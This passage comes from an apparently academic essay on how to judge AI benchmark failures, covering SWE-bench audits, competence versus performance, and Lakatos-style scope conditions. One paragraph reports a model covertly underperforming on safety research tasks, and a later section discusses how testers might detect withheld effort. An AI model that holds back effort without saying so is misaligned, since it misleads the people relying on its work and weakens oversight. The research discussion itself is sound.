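Mayo also describes a way to block a bad excuse. Researchers create a situation in which the blamed factor has every opportunity to produce the failure, and see whether the failure occurs. In the egg example, the developer blamed the instruction to give only a number. A tester could add that instruction to problems that the model solves when it writes out its steps. If the model still gets them right, the instruction probably didn't cause the original failure. The developer can always think of another excuse, but she puts the burden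 of supporting it on whoever offers it.

Gershman recounts how physicists used such a check to settle a dispute in the 1920s. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen, which he took as evidence that atoms were emitting particles under bombardment, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none. James Chadwick had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen when no particles could reach it. They reported flashes at the same rate as before, so Chadwick could conclude that they were unreliable without knowing whether the atoms emitted particles.

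*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) shares Mayo's view that auxiliary assumptions can have their own track record. It argues that researchers can measure how well these assumptions have stood up to testing and use this to decide what to revise. It makes this argument to defend falsificationism, Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute its theories.

Mayo's criticism is strongest when the probabilities are mere opinions. It is weaker once someone has measured how often a kind of test goes wrong, because both sides can then inspect the basis for the trust in the formula. Mayo admits that her own method also leaves some disputes open. If a company has withdrawn a model, nobody can rerun the egg problem with a better prompt, but people still have to decide how much the old failure should count.

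Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, shows what measured error rates can establish without any starting probabilities. He imagines that a company has tried its tuberculosis test on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known to be free of it. The test was positive for 997 of the first group and 2 of the second, so a positive result is about 500 times more probable if the patient is ill. A second company's test gave 990 and 5, a ratio of 198. If a patient tests positive and nobody remembers which company's kit the doctor used, the result still strongly favours illness. But it is very weak evidence about which kit was used, because even for a patient known to be ill, the probabilities of a positive result from the two kits are in the ratio 997 to 990. Sober concludes that evidence can bear very differently on a hypothesis and on an auxiliary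 assumption, even when the prediction needed both.

To measure such error rates, the companies needed patients whose condition they already knew. People who check AI benchmarks usually have to work out the right answers again, at some expense.

### An audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a human fixed it, then writes a change to the code. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. When OpenAI put the set together in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each candidate task, so users had good reason to trust it.

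OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the hidden tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution did not need. One task required a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide because they checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

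We can put these figures into Strevens's formula. About 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full set, are faulty, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Someone who draws a task at random should therefore be at most about 0.84 confident that it is fair. If they began with 0.8 confidence that a model can do any fair task of this kind, a failure should lower their confidence in the model to about 0.40. If they know that the task is one of the 138 that gave o3 trouble, they should be only 0.41 confident that it is fair, and the same failure should lower their confidence in the model only to 0.70.

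The research organisation Epoch AI judged the benchmark's error rate "relatively low" in its own review, although its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Even if a test's overall error rate is fairly low, the test can be to blame for most of a strong model's failures. Suppose that 10 tasks in 100 are impossible. A model that can do half of the fair tasks will fail 45 of them and the 10 impossible ones, so the test is at fault in 18 percent of its failures. A model that can do 98 percent of the fair tasks will fail about two of them and the same 10 impossible ones, so the test is at fault in about 85 percent. A benchmark can therefore become a poor source of counterexamples within a year as models improve.

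OpenAI had an interest in this result, since its own models were failing the tasks. But the same audit cast doubt on its models' successes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. When OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, all of them could reproduce the human solution or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. A model that had seen the answers could thus pass hidden tests that rejected correct work from models that had not.

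OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a researcher's final judgment put the figure at 27.4 percent, and a separate review by five engineers per task put it at 34.1 percent. The engineers found that in 9.4 percent of all tasks, the most common fault was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

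The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70. At least a tenth of the tasks must therefore be broken ones that the leading model passed anyway, whether because the tests were lax, because the model guessed what they required, or because it had seen the solution. Errors in a test can raise a score as well as lower it.

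### When the experts are wrong

Errors in the answer key become harder to find as the questions get harder. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The study tested five AI agents, which are models with tools for tasks such as searching the web and running programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the final answer on 49 of the 50 problems.

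Astra's score was lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who wrote the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with Astra. A reader who saw only the original marks would have had several false counterexamples, each backed by a specialist.

The single remaining failure is also a doubtful counterexample. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution relies somewhat on a play on the question's wording. None of the five agents solved it. The team kept the problem because researchers do sometimes have to work from slightly imprecise data. The failure may show that the agents have a real weakness on problems of this type, but one problem is not enough to tell.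 Two other questions left a convention unspecified, and the team accepted the agents' different choices.

The other physics benchmarks have similar problems. *TheoPhysEval* cites recent work suggesting that some of them grade answers inaccurately. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded leading benchmarks found broken evaluations, and also found that models were close to the maximum score.

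If testers recheck only the answers that a model got wrong, their corrections can only raise its score. This matters less in *TheoPhysEval*, where the answers are long numbers or sequences that nobody could guess, so an expert and an agent who made unrelated mistakes would almost never arrive at the same one. They could still agree on a wrong answer if both relied on the same faulty formula from the literature. Programming tests offer less protection, because a lax test will pass many different incomplete solutions, and an auditor who looks only at failures will miss them.

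## When poor performance hides an ability

A model can have an ability and still fail a fair test of it, even when the answer key is correct. The developer in the egg example complained only that the instruction to leave out the working stopped the model from using a skill it had. Linguists and psychologists describe such cases as a gap between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what a person or system shows of that ability on a particular occasion.

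### From grammar to machines

In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know of their language from what they manage to say and understand. Most people lose track of "The nurse the doctor the patient sued trained resigned". But English grammar allows the sentence, and a reader with a pencil can work out that the patient sued the doctor, who had trained the nurse. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that such sentences overload working memory. This also explains why they get harder with each added clause, which a gap in people's knowledge of grammar would not explain.

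In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons between people and machines. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes his definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about another person's false belief because she doesn't understand the wording of the question.

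In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge", which some people would say no machine can have. They complain that researchers almost always apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, doubting that a success shows competence but accepting that a failure shows its absence.

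### Three kinds of obstacle

A test may require a skill other than the one its makers want to measure. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

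Limits on computation can also cause failures. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so writing out its steps lets it do more. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can instead repeat an internal step as often as the tester chooses. In one question, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what. With few repetitions it wrongly favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks". Only the number of repetitions changed, so Millière and Rathkopf conclude that too little computation caused the error. The developer's excuse in the egg example also appeals to a limit on computation.

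The third obstacle is interference between mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with its results on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a similar finding in language models. A model can have a circuit that handles syllogisms on any subject, but stored facts about the world can override it when a valid conclusion is unbelievable.

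Sometimes it is unclear whether the obstacle behind a failure is separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the new version requires counting positions, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. But someone who cannot count along an unfamiliar alphabet cannot solve the puzzle in that alphabet. Whether they lack "analogical reasoning" depends on how broadly the term is defined, so another experiment will not settle the question.

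### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Language models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) traces the problem to the way models receive text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are chunks chosen by how often they occur, and gives the model a number for each. "Strawberry" may become "str", "aw" and "berry", with no separate number for any letter.

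According to a common argument against attributing mental capacities to models, a model with a capacity should succeed at every type of task for which that capacity is enough, so a failure at one of them should lower our confidence that it has the capacity. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) accept this reasoning only when there is no equally good explanation of the failure that is compatible with having the capacity. They think there is such an explanation when a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry". The model has no direct access to the letters, so its failure resembles a perceptual limit and is little evidence of how well it reasons. Similarly, someone who cannot read a distant sign without glasses may still be literate.

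The comparison with poor eyesight is imperfect, because tokens hide the letters without destroying the information. *Understanding LLM Failures* points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2. A model that had learned the count for each token could add them up. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) notes that models learn about spelling even though their training does not present it explicitly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models often represented letters well in their early layers but failed to carry the information forward to later ones.

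A failure caused by a true perceptual limit would still count as a failure at the task. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a system that cannot tell two inputs apart must get at least one wrong if no answer is right for both. For example, a model that received identical input for two words with different numbers of r's could not count r's reliably, however well it reasoned.

So the excuse may protect the claim that a model reasons well, but the model still cannot be trusted to count letters. A user checking a crossword gets the wrong number whatever the cause. The developer can instead claim that the model can count letters by writing and running a short program, since the program works on letters, but the user then needs a system that lets the model run programs.

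Leading models later learned to answer the famous question of how many r's are in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 some of them still failed on slight variations. Gemini answered wrongly when the question had an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. The paper also offers evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. Those models are a year old, but if a question is in the training data, a right answer to it shows little about letter counting in general.

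### Probabilities and prompted answers

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. A tester with access to those probabilities can check whether the model gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The tester could instead ask the model which sentence is better English, but answering also requires the model to understand the question and report a judgment.

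Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models: three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. There were four tasks:

- predicting the last word of 384 simple sentences and 222 news extracts
- choosing the more plausible ending in 395 pairs, such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview
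- judging the grammar of sentences from 735 pairs, one sentence at a time
- judging the same pairs side by side

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 model, which did best at word prediction when given an instruction. The methods also agreed less as the tasks and prompts became less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on prompted questions does not prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule. They suggested treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its prompted answers as its performance.

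Hu and Levy's small trial in Chinese is a reason for caution about that suggestion. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of sentences, its accuracy was 0.6 by direct measurement and 0.8 with prompts. They suspect that a model optimised for English benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompts. If so, the direct method also places demands on the model, and a tester who equated probabilities with competence would have underestimated its ability.

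The six models are long out of date, but later work has found the same kind of gap. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Hu and Frank found in 2024 that direct measurement often did better across models of different sizes. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model without chat training may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the required format, yet still give the right completion a higher probability. Outsiders often cannot check these probabilities. For example, OpenAI stopped giving users arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

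### Katzir's objection

The linguist Roni Katzir thinks the distinction between competence and performance is part of the best explanation of human mistakes but does not apply to language models. In *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation* (2026), he says of the models that "their errors are competence errors". As Hu and Levy reconstruct his reasoning, a model's probabilities follow entirely from its design, its weights (the numbers set in training) and the preceding text, and the model computes them in full every time. On this view, unlike a tired reader, a model has no knowledge that goes unused. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, which Katzir co-wrote, adds that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change what current models do with nested sentences.

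Katzir had tried this with GPT-3.5. He gave it a sentence in which a dog painted a cat, the cat taught a mouse and the mouse sang, and asked what the mouse and the cat did. The model called the sentence nonsensical, and did so again when he told it to think a bit longer.

That result is weak evidence about extra time, because GPT-3.5 just produced another short answer. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of steps before answering, and Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which letting models write more steps raised their scores on hard mathematics and science questions. The glow-stick result shows the same effect without written steps. Katzir could reply that written steps are new input, so the model that succeeds is in a different situation from the one that failed. But a reader's pencil notes are also new input, and linguists take success with a pencil as a sign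 that the reader already knew the grammar.

Extra resources can therefore reveal an ability in a model, and the general form of Katzir's objection fails. His narrower point, about whether language models explain human language, is less affected. He says there is no evidence that nested sentences give models the difficulty they give people, and a theory of human language has to account for that difficulty. Millière (2024) thinks in *Language Models as Models of Language* that it is premature to dismiss the models even as a way to explain human language, since researchers can control a model's training data and intervene on its internal workings.

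### Whether the distinction can protect any claim

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) raises a Quinean objection to Chomsky. All evidence for an inner language faculty comes from performance, so a claim about the faculty itself may be unfalsifiable. The same objection applies to a developer who responds to every failure by saying the system's competence is intact.

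The charge is fair if the developer never says what got in the way. If the developer names the obstacle, the excuse can be tested, because the model should succeed once the obstacle is removed. Lampinen's excuse for the models passed such a test. The "ideal conditions" in the definition of competence must also have some limit, or a model would count as competent at anything it could do when given the answer.

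Sceptics also have a protective rule, which Rushing (2024) calls the overattribution heuristic in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. People readily see minds in machines, so under this rule, behaviour doesn't count as evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system has it. The reason might be that the system has a feature such as symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to.

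Rushing first rejects a cruder rule, that failures count against an ability but successes don't count in its favour. If a failure would lower someone's confidence, a success must raise it, because otherwise they could expect, before seeing any result, to become more sceptical. He then states the more careful rule in terms of probability. A pass by itself leaves the probability of the ability unchanged, but a pass raises it among systems with the feature, and a failure lowers it among systems without the feature. Among systems that pass, those with the feature are more likely to have the ability.

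These conditions have an odd consequence, which an invented set of 60 systems can illustrate.

| Test result | Have the ability, among those with the feature | Have the ability, among those without it | Have the ability, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9 of 10 | 6 of 20 | 15 of 30 |
| Fail | 14 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 15 of 30 |

Half the systems in each row have the ability, so a pass alone is uninformative, as the rule requires. But only 10 of the 30 systems that passed have the feature, compared with 20 of the 30 that failed. Rushing proves that this must happen whenever the conditions hold. Passing is evidence of the ability within each column, so it can be uninformative overall only if the feature is rarer among systems that pass. Failing is then evidence of the feature, so a dustbin's failure to answer questions would make it more likely to have symbol grounding.

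The proof works against the strict rule, but Rushing's argument against a milder rule, on which a pass is very weak evidence, is less convincing. He argues that the milder rule usually leads to the same absurdity or else requires sophisticated behaviour to be common. Suppose that 1,000 systems pass and 1,000 fail. Of those that pass, 20 have the feature, and 18 of these have the ability. Of those that fail, 10 have the feature, and 5 of these have the ability. Among the systems without the feature, 2 that pass and 1 that fails have the ability. A pass then raises the probability that a system has the ability only from 1.3 to 2 percent, yet the feature is twice as common among systems that pass. A sceptic who thinks the feature is rare can therefore hold the milder rule without accepting the absurd conclusion about dustbins.

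Rushing instead proposes judging behaviour by the available theories of what could produce it, weighted by their probability, and revising those theories when a system does something they implied was unlikely. A sceptic who follows this advice can still discount a success, but has to say what else would explain it.

### Success without the ability, and withheld effort

Poor performance often has a cause other than a missing ability. *Representation in large language models* discusses BERT, an early language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied partly on a shortcut, treating the second sentence as a consequence if all its words appeared in the first. This works for "The dog barked and the cat slept" and "The cat slept", but fails for "The dog that chased the cat slept" and "The cat slept". Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly define an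 ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to write one.

An unfamiliar method is not necessarily a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a giant table of memorised sums, which is useless for a new sum, with a general procedure for addition that no human uses. They would call a model competent if it used the procedure, but not if it used the table. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for denying a model's competence merely because its method isn't ours.

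A system may also fail because it holds back. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Harding and Sharadin ask whether a model succeeds when it tries, so on their view such results would not show a lack of ability. Someone relying on the work is still worse off than if the model had openly refused, because they don't know that anything is missing.

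### Telling "cannot" from "did not"

If a model succeeds after a tester gives it help to remove a suspected obstacle, the help may have supplied the ability instead of revealing it. For instance, examples in a prompt might teach the model a rule. Testers can check by giving the same help to a system that they have good reason to think lacks the ability. If that system also succeeds, the help probably supplied the ability.

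The pattern of failures is harder to interpret. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with paired questions about chains of items placed in front of or behind one another. As the chains grew from 4 to 1,024 items, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98.3 to 73.1 percent, and the share of pairs with both answers right fell from 97.0 to 56.8 percent. A shortage of resources would produce a gradual decline like this, as it does when people try to follow nested clauses, but so would a crude method that goes wrong slightly more often with each added item. A tester could separate these explanations by keeping the chain length fixed and varying how much working the model may do.

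Researchers who have access to a model's internal workings can look for the ability there. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish between showing that a model encodes information and showing that it uses that information. The tool that reads out the information may have learned the task itself, and the model may not use what it encodes. Changing the model's internal states gives stronger evidence of use. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal states made it worse at matching verbs to subjects. In the letter-counting case, researchers could try restoring the early information about letters in the later layers. If the counts became correct, the model already had a way of counting and lacked only the information about letters.

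To check whether a model is withholding effort, a tester can keep the task the same and change only its stated purpose. A large difference in results would suggest that the model held back on one version, but equal results would not rule out that it held back on both. The tester can also give the model some further training, too brief to teach it the skill. If the failures then disappear, the model probably had the skill already.

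The clearest cases of an AI system being unable to do something are those with a proof, such as a proof that a system cannot tell two inputs apart, or that a calculation is too long for a model to complete without writing out steps. But a proof covers only its stated conditions, and the model in the second example may succeed when it is allowed to write out the steps.

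## When a failure may be excluded as out of scope

Unlike a proof, which includes its conditions, a capability claim often gets a condition only after somebody finds a failure and the speaker replies that they never meant the claim to cover such a case. The reply adds a scope condition, a stated limit on the tasks, settings or users that a claim covers. Some late conditions are sensible corrections and others are excuses. Lakatos examined both kinds in mathematics, where it is easy to see what is lost with each.

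### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

Lakatos wrote *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64) as a conversation between a teacher and advanced students. They discuss Euler's conjecture that every polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher presents a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Cauchy imagines that the surface is made of rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. The flat network has one face fewer, so V − E + F should now be 1. He then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Next, he removes triangles from the outside, one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still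 does not change. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A student then describes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. Its two surfaces together have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula gives 4. Lakatos's characters respond in four ways.

**Surrender** means giving up the conjecture. A student called Gamma demands this because "a single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts, the teacher admits the conjecture is in trouble but values the proof because it divides the conjecture into smaller claims that the class can examine.

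**Monster-barring** means redefining a term to exclude a counterexample. Another student, Delta, calls the hollow cube a monster and says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra. A classmate then joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and Delta changes the definition again. Each new definition saves the formula only by changing which shapes it covers.

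**Exception-barring** means restricting a claim to a domain where it seems safe, in this case the convex polyhedra, which have no dents, hollows or holes. The formula is true of them, but the restriction excludes more than it needs to. An L-shaped block is not convex but still satisfies the formula, since it has 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

**Lemma-incorporation** means finding the step in the proof that the counterexample violates and making it a condition of the conjecture. Cauchy assumed that the surface could be stretched flat once a face was removed. The hollow cube violates this assumption, because removing a face from the outer surface leaves the inner surface closed. The L-shaped block satisfies it, so the revised conjecture covers the block, which the restriction to convex polyhedra had excluded.

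Even this method has a drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Each new condition narrows the conjecture, until it may amount only to the claim that the formula holds for the polyhedra for which it holds. A crude condition also excludes polyhedra that fit the formula. A rule against all polyhedra with holes would exclude a picture frame, for which 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, but also a cube with a square hole drilled through it, for which 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Mathematicians eventually found a more general formula. If a polyhedron has a single connected surface, g holes through it and no ring-shaped faces, then V − E + F = 2 − 2g. This formula predicts the picture frame's value of 0, which had been an exception, and a frame with two openings should give −2.

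### The same responses to a wrong answer

Suppose a developer claims that a model can solve word problems. A user asks it how many eggs a farmer packed if he filled 7 crates with 24 eggs each while his 3 dogs watched. The model subtracts the 3 dogs from the 168 eggs and answers 165.

The developer could surrender and withdraw the claim. That would be right if the claim was that the model never fails, but hasty if it was that the model usually succeeds. A monster-barring developer would say that a question with irrelevant dogs is not a real word problem. Customers would then have to guess which of their own questions count as real word problems. An exception-barring developer would limit the claim to problems from the textbook used in testing. The narrower claim is probably safe, but it excludes many problems the model can solve and leaves the error unexplained.

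To incorporate the lemma, the developer would look for the assumption that failed, perhaps that the model uses only the numbers it needs. The revised claim would cover only problems without unnecessary numbers. Anyone could test this diagnosis by deleting the dogs or by replacing "3 dogs" with "a brown dog". If the diagnosis is right, the model should solve the problem after either change.

Sceptics who claim that a model cannot do word problems have the same choices when it gets one right. They can withdraw the claim, say that the problem was really just a sum, or narrow the claim to long problems. They can also look for what made the success possible, such as a familiar type of question, and predict that the model will fail without it.

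The comparison with mathematics is limited because nobody has a proof that a model can do word problems. The class could search Cauchy's proof for the faulty assumption, but developers have to find theirs by experiment, and the revised claim may still be false.

### Claims hedged with "other things being equal"

Instead of stating each limit, a speaker can say that the model can do word problems "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus* in Latin. Economists often hedge this way. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, discuss the rule that if demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, its price will rise. The rule fails if sellers don't know about the demand, or if a natural disaster disrupts the market, and nobody could list every such exception. As Marc Lange described the dilemma, the rule is false without a hedge, but with one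 it seems to mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

In 1995 the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried to give the hedge some content. On their view, a person who uses it implicitly promises to name what interfered each time the rule fails (explained in *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011). The interfering factor must also explain something besides the exception. For example, a heated metal bar should expand, but it may not if somebody is hammering on its ends. The hammering meets the requirement because it also explains the noise and the dents.

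Gerhard Schurz proved in 2001 that this condition excludes very little. If every event has causes sufficient to produce it, then whenever a rule fails, some causes explain the failure. Those causes nearly always have other effects as well, so they count as independent, and almost any rule meets the condition. One such rule is that, other things being equal, a model can do word problems if its name has an even number of letters. When such a model fails, something in its weights, the prompt or the random choice of words explains both the failure and other features of the reply. The claim that these models cannot do word problems also meets the condition, because their successes can be explained in the same way.

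Someone who wants to excuse a failure must also name a cause that is compatible with the model having the claimed ability. "The model never learned to subtract" is an independent explanation for a wrong answer, because it also explains many other wrong answers, but giving it concedes that the model lacks the ability.

Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, has a better answer to claims like the one about names. He thinks the speaker is talking about a particular causal mechanism, and that the hedge limits the claim to cases where nothing blocks the mechanism, interferes with it or undoes its effect. Printing money causes inflation, for instance, but not if people keep the new notes in their mattresses. An economist can use the hedge without knowing everything that might interfere, much as a scientist can have a theory about gold without fully understanding what gold is. No mechanism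 connects the length of a model's name with its arithmetic, so the claim about names is false.

Strevens accepts that scientists sometimes cannot tell whether their own hedge covers a case. A user who gets a wrong answer is in the same position until somebody finds out how the model works. So even if Strevens is right about what the hedge means, his account does not help the user decide whether the failure counts against the claim.

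Earman and Roberts, writing before Strevens, found none of the existing defences of such hedges acceptable. They contrast an open-ended hedge with a definite condition for applying a theory. An astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict a planet's path may assume that gravity is the only force acting on it, which is a substantial assumption but can be stated in one sentence. Earman and Roberts say that physicists look for another law when they find exceptions to a proposed fundamental law that they cannot cover with explicit conditions. They doubt that economics or psychology can find laws without exceptions, and think that these sciences should not base their standing on hedged laws.

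Developers can also state the conditions under which a claim holds, if they know them, for example that the problem is in English and that the model may write out its steps. If they don't know the conditions, they can report a success rate on a described sample of problems. A claim such as "It solved 90 percent of 500 problems from this textbook" already allows for exceptions, so it needs no hedge.

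### Tests for an exclusion

The discussion so far suggests five tests for deciding whether to exclude a result.

| Test | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|
| The speaker stated the limit beforehand, or has independent support for it | Yes |
| Removing the alleged cause restores success | No, but a clear negative result defeats the excuse |
| The limit predicts other failures | No, but correct predictions add weight |
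| The speaker applies the limit equally to successes and to human comparison groups | Yes |
| What remains covers the use for which the speaker made the claim | Yes, if the speaker still recommends the system for that use |

A limit passes the opening test only if someone can apply it without knowing how the model answered. "Problems without unnecessary numbers" is clear enough, but "questions that don't confuse the model" is not, because people can identify those questions only by seeing the failures. If the developer published the limit before the failure, it needs no further support, since nobody could have fitted it to the case. If the developer adds it later, they need evidence for the cause they have named, such as a software log showing that the model received only half of the question. Schurz's result shows why it is not enough that some cause must exist.

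Removing the alleged cause of a failure often gives the best evidence, but the experiment is easy to get wrong. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each problem, whether or not the problem contains unnecessary numbers. A developer collects the problems it failed, deletes those numbers and asks again. The model now solves 80 percent of them, so the numbers appear to have caused the failures. But it would have done equally well on a second try at the original versions, because it had failed them by chance. The developer should therefore ask both versions again and compare the results.

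This test cannot be required, because developers withdraw old models. But if testers run it with a proper comparison and the failures continue, the alleged cause does not explain them.

A good explanation should also predict failures nobody has seen yet. If unnecessary numbers are to blame, the model should have trouble with a train problem that mentions the driver's age. Such predictions are central to Lakatos's account of research programmes, but not every exclusion needs them. A server fault that lasted a few minutes may explain one wrong answer without predicting any others that people can still check.

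An exclusion should cover successes as well as failures, because dropping only the failures inflates the success rate. Suppose a model solves 48 of 60 plain problems and 20 of 40 problems with unnecessary numbers, for an overall score of 68 percent. If the developer drops the 20 failures on problems with unnecessary numbers, the score becomes 68 out of 80, or 85 percent, which is higher than the model's score on either kind of problem. Dropping all 40 gives the correct score for plain problems, 80 percent. A claim that the model can *sometimes* solve problems with unnecessary numbers is different, because one genuine success supports it however many failures there are.

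The same rule applies to people. If the developer says the model does as well as twelve-year-olds and drops the problems with unnecessary numbers from the model's score, those problems must come out of the children's scores too, because the extra numbers may also mislead children.

A failure can fall outside a narrowed claim and still matter to a customer. Suppose a developer narrows its claim to exclude problems with unnecessary numbers, and 40 percent of a school's problems contain them. The claim then covers only 60 percent of the school's problems. The developer may keep making it, but it no longer supports using the model for all of them.

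### Five hard cases

A developer can reasonably exclude a trick question if the trick doesn't test the ability being claimed. For example, a riddle asks where to bury the survivors of a plane crash on a border. If a model chooses a country, the failure can be excluded when the claim is about geography, but it should count when the claim is that the model reads carefully. Because it is easy to call a question a trick after a model fails it, someone who has not seen the model's answers should decide which questions are tricks. If a question has two defensible answers, testers should remove it for everyone.

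**Adversarial inputs** are designed to make a system fail. An example is a photograph with changes too small for people to see. A developer could limit a claim about image recognition to unaltered photographs. This limit has independent support if random changes of the same size don't cause failures, because the failures then depend on deliberate design. The exclusion is acceptable for an app that sorts holiday pictures, but not for a filter that blocks banned images, because people have a reason to alter images to get past it. A fair comparison with people is hard because an attacker can try 10,000 altered pictures on a model, but a human volunteer wouldn't look at that many.

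**Missing tools.** A model's failure at long multiplication without tools is out of scope if the developer claimed only that it could do the task by running a program, and if the customer's system allows this. But the tool must not simply supply the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the setting the test imitates. This is a useful standard for tools in general. An accounting test can allow a calculator if accountants will have one, but not a web search that finds the test's answer key.

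**Rare languages.** Suppose a model fails a word problem in Faroese but solves it in English. Language was probably the obstacle, so the failure is weak evidence about the model's arithmetic. It still counts against a claim that people anywhere can use the model in their own language. If the model succeeds when told to translate the problem first, it can do problems in Faroese with that instruction. A comparison with people should use Faroese speakers, unless the developer claims only that the model does better than people who don't know the language.

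**An outdated version.** An older version's failures do not count against a claim about the current one, but a developer who excludes them should not cite the older version's successes as evidence for the claim. The claim should name the version it covers, because otherwise the developer can answer every failure by saying that an update has fixed it. The older version's failures still matter to a hospital that uses that version.

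### Excluding successes

Sceptics who exclude a success should meet the same standards. Suppose a sceptic says that a model cannot do word problems and dismisses a correct answer as the result of contamination. The sceptic needs some evidence, such as a copy of the problem that was online before the model was trained. The sceptic should then test the model on new problems, which removes the alleged cause. If the model fails them, the sceptic has a good case. If it solves them, contamination does not explain its success, even if the original problem was in its training data.

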